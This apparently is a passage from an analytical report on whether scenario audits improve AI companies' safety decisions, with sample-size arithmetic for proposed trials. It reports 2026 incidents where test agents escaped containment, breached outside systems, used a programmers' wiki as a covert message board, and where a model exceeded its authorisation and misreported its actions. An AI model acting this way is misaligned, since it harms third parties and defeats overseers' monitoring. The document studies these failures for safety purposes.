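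Anthropic's records show that a company may have to deal with many flags. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments after faults began appearing faster than staff could fix them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic flags as false positives. When one environment in ten has a problem, a reviewer can learn little from a flag about which problem is dangerous.

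OpenAI has not published the equivalent figures, so nobody can say how much the alert of 27 June stood out. Suppose, for illustration, that the company traces three alerts a year to tests that have gone beyond their limits. Stopping the tests for two days each time, as it did in July, would take up six days a year, which seems reasonable. With 100 such alerts, the same rule would stop testing for more than half the year.

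The company has since chosen a stricter default for the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders on 27 June had found that their alert was genuine, so this rule would presumably have stopped the run if somebody had rated the alert as severe.

The emails have a selection problem too. The public knows about them because employees spoke to a newspaper after the intrusion. Other employees may have written equally urgent emails about dangers that never materialised, but reporters have had no reason to ask for those. Similarly, the people who told Reuters that they were not surprised by the discovery of a recording device at OpenAI said so only after the event.

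The number of other alarms is therefore a better excuse for some dates than for others. The complaints since 2022 and METR's list from May look like signals among many others. The two emails are more specific, but how much they stood out depends on the rest of the executives' correspondence. The excuse is much weaker for late June and early July, because OpenAI's staff had by then confirmed that its agents were out of bounds, and the remaining decision was whether to stop.

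Independent investigators have not examined that decision. Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes late May, and they studied the behaviour of models, not staff. The public account of who knew what comes mainly from OpenAI, which said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. More documents may emerge, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve its records.

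### Cases that someone went looking for

Most of the known cases were found because somebody searched for them. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's announcement. When it published its report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Another case involves a German-language wiki for programmers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used it as a private message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits, and that the wiki's moderators were already deleting their pages in June. The moderators saw unwanted edits on a quiet website and had no way to know that an AI company might have wanted to hear about them. The edits might have been the earliest outside warning if anyone had connected them to the company.

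Two researchers found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. The article also reports that OpenAI had learned of the case some weeks earlier and had not made it public. The researchers identified the agents mainly from account names and server logs that pointed to a cloud service OpenAI uses. The Next Web calls this evidence circumstantial, though the way the agents shared tricks and made backup pages strengthens it.

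The same article says that OpenAI and Anthropic had never found an agent breakout by automated detection. That is too strong, because an automated alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents. Automated tools had also caught the activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the response fell short both times.

OpenAI then searched more widely for other cases. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September the company had notified dozens of outside parties and was still reviewing past activity. The cases ranged from agents getting around access controls to agents posting unwanted material on websites, and the Hugging Face incident remained the most severe.

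These numbers can't yet serve as a base rate. There is no published number of runs to set against "dozens", and Anthropic's figure of one in 23,500 covers only hacking tests and only intrusions that its reviewers recognised. Comparing companies by their known incidents is also unfair. 杨 notes that OpenAI has had more worrying incidents than its rivals, but it has also carried out a broad search under pressure from prosecutors and the press. A company that had never checked its old test records would have the same clean history as one whose tests really were sealed.

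## What would show that scenario audits improve AI safety decisions

No published trial seems to have tested whether scenario audits lead AI companies to better decisions. Several of the 2026 failures resulted mainly from assumptions that somebody could have checked, but that does not show that audits would improve decisions.

### What companies promise now

A threat model is a company's account of how a particular harm could happen, such as the steps by which someone might use an AI model to make a biological weapon. It serves as a scenario because the company designs its safeguards around it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked at whether anyone outside the company checks these accounts. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for managing catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria.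 The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

Only Anthropic mentioned outside validation of its threat models, and only for security audits. For its main areas of risk, it promised to make "a compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and most serious threats, but it did not promise outside review. No company scored above 10% on having a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet. Only Google DeepMind openly acknowledged that safeguards against a misaligned model depend on assumptions, and it did not state the assumptions behind any particular safeguard.

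These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report on test results, although its framework committed the company to sharing them. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

Stelling and colleagues write that raising the median to the level of the best current practice could make AI substantially safer if better frameworks are associated with lower risk, but they do not test that condition. The two companies with the highest scores, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also the two that disclosed the test-containment failures of 2026. The disclosures are weak evidence against the scores, since both companies had searched their own records and others may not have, but they don't support the scores either.

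### Proposals and one real review

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that people who approve an AI system should have to show that they understand the decision. The proposal includes a recorded premortem, in which the decision-maker imagines that six months have passed and the decision has proved unsafe, then explains what they misjudged. The project group evaluates the answer, adds any new insight to the safety case, and keeps the record for a future audit.

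The team tested the wider method on an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. Over 12 weeks, four team members played the safety experts and the decision-makers. They found serious objections to the safety case and changed the question from whether to deploy the coding agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. They also compared the safety case with official guidance on human insiders and noticed dangers the case had left out, such as the AI manipulating employees.

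The method changed a decision, but the decision was imaginary, and no second team worked on the same case without the method. Barrett and colleagues devised the premortem and the other tests of understanding but had not yet given them to anybody. Their plan to have the project group evaluate the premortem by consensus also looks weak, because people who share a blind spot would approve a premortem with the same blind spot.

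Janssen is stricter about independence in his procedure for company boards. He treats a review as compromised if the reviewers report to the person whose strategy they are reviewing, or if managers can edit the findings before the board sees them. But he describes his report as a design and says it "is not an empirical study".

Outsiders have audited at least one real AI safety argument, Google DeepMind's case that its model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers do not share. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two reviewers each examined every step in one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. They found undefined terms, missing justifications and unanswered objections. Barrett and colleagues, who reused the argument for RobotCorp, noticed that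 it also relied on Google's internal oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not get.

That is a good example of an assumption an audit can reveal. It shows that careful reviewers find faults in a real safety argument, which is the lowest level of evidence on the scale from longer lists of problems to fewer accidents.

### A decision that did change

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI confirmed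 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

The episode shows that a bad test result can stop a release at a company where, three months earlier, a genuine alert had not stopped a test. It does not show that an audit would have the same effect. The evaluations measured the model's behavior, whereas an audit would have examined the company's assumptions, for example that a model behaves the same way in an evaluation as in real use.

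The July intrusion may also explain the decision better than the tests do. OpenAI writes in *path to astra* that it paused some training for two weeks after the intrusion, including some for Astra, and used the time partly to strengthen its alignment training and thresholds. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have failed a standard that did not exist in June. OpenAI could find out by scoring the model against its June thresholds, and its earlier, released models against the new ones. If GPT-6.1 Astra would also have failed in June, the stricter thresholds made no difference to this decision.

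It is harder to tell whether the decision was right. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks it probably was, but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Nobody will learn what the model would have done in customers' hands, just as nobody would have learned that Thiokol's advice was correct if NASA had waited for a warmer day. To judge the company's standards, a researcher would need to examine many such decisions, including those where the company had doubts about a model but released it anyway.

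### Planting flaws in safety arguments

An experimenter can test scenario audits without the missing outcome by planting faults in a safety argument. Each reviewer would receive a mock argument for releasing an AI model. One step might claim that a test environment has no internet access and cite an outside firm's document saying so, though nobody had tried to connect. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would hold a scenario audit, and the rest would spend the same number of hours on an ordinary review. The experimenter would then compare how many of the faults each group found and how many false alarms it raised.

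The planted flaws should include more than the kinds audits are good at finding. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, a 2025 paper, sorts weaknesses in six real safety arguments into seven broad categories, and an experimenter could plant some from each.

Suppose that ordinary reviewers find a planted flaw 30% of the time and that audits raise this to 50%. Researchers usually design a trial with a 5% significance level, so that if audits did nothing it would report a difference only one time in 20. They also ask for 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, the number of reviewers needed in each group is

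n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 30% and 50%, the numerator is about 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, so the trial needs 93 reviewers in each group.

Finding 186 people who can review an AI safety argument may be difficult. Planting five flaws in each argument would reduce the number needed, but by less than a factor of five, because a reviewer who finds one flaw tends to find the others too. If the correlation between one reviewer's results on different flaws is 0.2, the trial needs 1.8 times as many results, or about 167 per group, which would take 34 reviewers per group.

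The number of false alarms matters as much as the number of flaws found. In one test that Barrett and colleagues propose, decision-makers look for two or three planted errors without knowing how many there are. They pass if they find and explain all of them, and well-argued false alarms do not count against them, so someone who challenged every line eloquently would pass. The figures below show how this could affect the review of an argument with 40 assumptions, two of them flawed, if audits make reviewers flag 15% of the sound assumptions instead of 5%.

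| Average per reviewer | Ordinary review | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found, out of 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Sound assumptions flagged, out of 38 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 15% |

The audit group may find more flaws only because it flags more of everything. To test this, researchers could ask all reviewers to rank their concerns and count only each reviewer's top three. If the audit group no longer found more flaws, the result would count against audits.

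A trial of this size that found no difference would rule out only a large benefit. With 93 reviewers in each group and both finding 30% of the flaws, the true gain from audits could still be as much as 13 percentage points. The trial could also overstate the benefit, because people who know they are in an experiment expect to find flaws. Some of the mock arguments should therefore contain no planted flaw. Reviewers should also say whether they would release the model, since finding a flaw is of little use if they approve the release anyway.

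### Lists sealed before a release

Mock arguments can contain only the flaws that an experimenter has thought of, but real releases can contain others. Before each release, a team could list the assumptions in its plan, and a neutral party could seal a dated copy. Janssen suggests recording a "falsification condition" for each assumption, an observation that would show it to be false. For the test environments of 2026, this might have been "a program inside the environment opens a connection to an outside website". The team would also rank the assumptions and estimate the chance that each one fails within a year.

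After a year, scorers would check which assumptions had failed, including those whose failure hurt nobody. Assumptions fail much more often than disasters happen, as the harmless misconfigurations Anthropic found after July show. Teams that held no audit would also seal their lists, so scorers could compare the two groups. If unaudited teams had the failed assumption among their top ten worries 10% of the time and audited teams 30% of the time, the formula gives a required sample of 62 failed assumptions, harmless or not, in each group.

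The scoring could go wrong in several ways:

- A team that lists 400 assumptions will have covered nearly everything, which is why only the top ten should count.
- Scorers who know what failed will tend to read a vague entry such as "the environment is secure" as a correct prediction. A precise falsification condition makes this harder, and so does hiding which lists came from audits.
- A team that notices a weak assumption will usually fix it, so it never fails and the audit gets no credit. The team needs to record each fix at the time, along with the reason for it.
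- Scoring before the year is over would bring in the bias towards early events that Lehmann found in forecasting records.

Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to log predictions before they see the answers, but their pass mark is too generous. An expert changes six things about the system, and the decision-maker passes if at least five predictions are "correct or well-reasoned". The expert would decide which wrong predictions were well reasoned after seeing the answers, and knowing the outcome distorts such judgements.

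Companies may not want to keep dated lists of their doubts, which would interest any investigator. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. A nervous team might list only the assumptions it felt sure of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that some rules already require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a release. Researchers could compare those reasons with what happened later, although a company writing for its regulator will choose the reasons that sound best.

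Sealed lists would be evidence against audits if audited teams were no more likely than other teams to rank the assumptions that failed near the top. The audited teams' probabilities would also be evidence against audits if they were no more accurate than predictions based only on how often such assumptions usually fail.

### Counting incidents

The direct way to find out whether audits prevent incidents is to choose at random which programmes hold an audit and then count the incidents in each group. If 10% of programmes have an incident without an audit and 5% have one with an audit, the same formula gives a sample size of about 435 programmes per group. If each of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed ran six comparable programmes a year, the trial would take about 12 years, and AI systems would have changed greatly by the end of it.

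Studying rarer incidents requires far larger groups. The last row below uses the rate Anthropic found in its hacking tests, about one intrusion in 23,500 runs.

| What the trial counts | Without audits | With audits | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 30% | 50% | 93 reviewers |
| Programmes with an incident | 10% | 5% | 435 programmes |
| Programmes with an incident | 2% | 1% | 2,319 programmes |
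| Test runs that lead to an intrusion | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 47,000 | 1.1 million runs |

Anthropic's review covered only 141,006 runs.

Researchers could count a more common fault instead, such as a test environment that fails a standard check. If audits halved a fault rate of 10%, a trial would need 435 environments per group to detect the drop, and a large developer may well have that many. The 10% rate is close to the share of training environments that Anthropic flagged in April. The trial would need more than 435 per group in practice, because environments that one team built will often share the same fault.

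Managers may refuse to leave half of their teams without audits for a whole trial. But a company that plans to audit every team cannot start auditing them all on the same day, so it can choose the order at random. The teams still waiting then show what would have happened without audits. If the fault rate falls from 12% to 6% in the audited teams and from 12% to 8% in the waiting teams, the audits are responsible for about 2 points of the fall, and something else is responsible for the other 4.

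Without the waiting teams for comparison, the audits would get credit for all 6 points. This would have been a serious problem in the summer of 2026, when a company that introduced audits just after the July intrusion would probably have been tightening its security at the same time, as OpenAI did when it added network controls and expanded its monitoring.

Staggered audits can still give misleading results. If managers start with the teams that worry them most, those teams will probably improve even if the audits do nothing, because an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one. Audited teams may also report more faults because they are looking harder, which would make the audits seem harmful. Running the same automatic check on every team's environments would avoid that problem. Waiting teams may hear what the audits found and fix their own environments early, which would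 make the audits seem less useful than they are. If none of these explanations applied and audited teams still had as many faults as waiting teams, the company should doubt that its audits prevent anything.

### Judges who do not know what happened

Asking participants would be the simplest way to evaluate audits, but their confidence is a poor measure of quality. A premortem, for example, lowers confidence whether or not the plan is bad. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who work on such arguments in various industries. Twelve had tried to defeat a case with counterarguments, and one called a big open discussion between the reviewers and the authors the best way to gain confidence.

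Independent judges could instead rate how well each company decided, using a file of what it knew on the day of its decision and without learning the result. Knowing the result shifted ratings by roughly one standard deviation in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment, and an audit would probably improve decisions by much less than that. If an audit improved the ratings by 0.4 standard deviations, the study would need about 100 decisions in each group, and judges who knew the results could easily hide the difference or create a false one.

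The judges may also rate a decision higher just because it was audited. Baron and Hershey's students gave a physician credit for ordering an X-ray that could not have changed the treatment. To check for this effect, the experimenter could give some judges the same file with every reference to the audit removed. If audited decisions rated higher only when the judges could see that there had been an audit, the ratings would reflect the audit's presence rather than better decisions, and the study would count against audits.

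The method suits ordinary decisions, such as whether to resume testing after repairing a server, but it doesn't work for famous ones, because judges would recognise them. Somebody also has to close each file on the day of the decision, because anyone who assembles it a year later will know which memos turned out to matter.

### False alarms and delay

Each of these studies should record how much time and labour the audits take. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which explores having language models review safety arguments, describes manual review as labour-intensive and very time-consuming. Some arguments run to hundreds of pages, and reviewers may have to extract the reasoning before they can assess it. The RobotCorp team had 12 weeks and did not finish parts of its analysis.

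If audits cut the share of programmes with an incident from 10% to 5%, a company has to hold 20 audits to prevent one incident. If each audit delays its programme by two weeks, that is 40 weeks of delay per incident prevented. The delay would be well worth it if the incident were an attack on another company's systems, but not if it were a misconfigured server that staff could repair in a day. If audits cut the share from 2% to 1%, preventing one incident takes 100 audits and 200 weeks of delay.

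False alarms take up time, and staff who have seen 20 audit findings come to nothing may also pay less attention to the next one, as can happen with tornado warnings. A trial could track this by recording how long teams take to respond to each finding and checking whether they slow down.

The fairest test compares scenario audits with something else the same people could do in the same hours. At Anthropic, for example, staff who spent a week reading transcripts might have been at least as likely to find the open internet connection as staff who spent it listing assumptions. Audits that were better than doing nothing but worse than reading transcripts would waste the staff's time.

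### Whether to hold audits without proof

Some people would argue that companies should hold audits now because audits are cheap and the potential harm is enormous. If an audit costs $200,000 and an incident costs $100 million, the audit pays for itself if it lowers the chance of an incident by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.8%. A trial would need about 350,000 programmes in each group to detect a change that small. An audit can therefore be worth its price even if no feasible trial could show that it reduces incidents, and a company that waited for such proof would never hold one.

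The possible size of the harm strengthens this argument. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries learned safety gradually from their accidents, but some AI harms could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to learn from them.

But the same arithmetic can count against audits. If an audit raised the chance of an incident by 0.2 points, the expected loss would also be $200,000, and no trial would detect the increase either. This would most likely happen through false assurance, as the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft suggests. A participant who played a decision-maker in the RobotCorp exercise noted that a polished argument can make readers feel they understand it before they do. Barrett and colleagues worry that this will get worse as staff use AI to write safety documents, because the text can look coherent when nobody understands it. Audits also take time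 from people who might otherwise be reading alerts.

This reply is stronger for some audits than for others. Trying to open an outside website from inside a test environment takes a few minutes, and a successful connection shows that the environment can reach the internet. A company does not need a trial to justify that check. False assurance is more of a risk with a long review that ends in a signed approval, especially if, like Anthropic's outside compliance reviews, it covers only whether staff followed the procedure.

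A company could begin those longer reviews now, in random order, rather than wait 12 years or adopt them without evidence. Meanwhile, it could run the planted-flaw trial, which needs a few dozen reviewers and no incidents. It should write down beforehand which result would make it stop, as Russell Alexander in effect asked the planners of the 1976 swine flu programme to do. For example, it might drop the long reviews if they find no more of the planted flaws than ordinary reviews do in the same number of hours.
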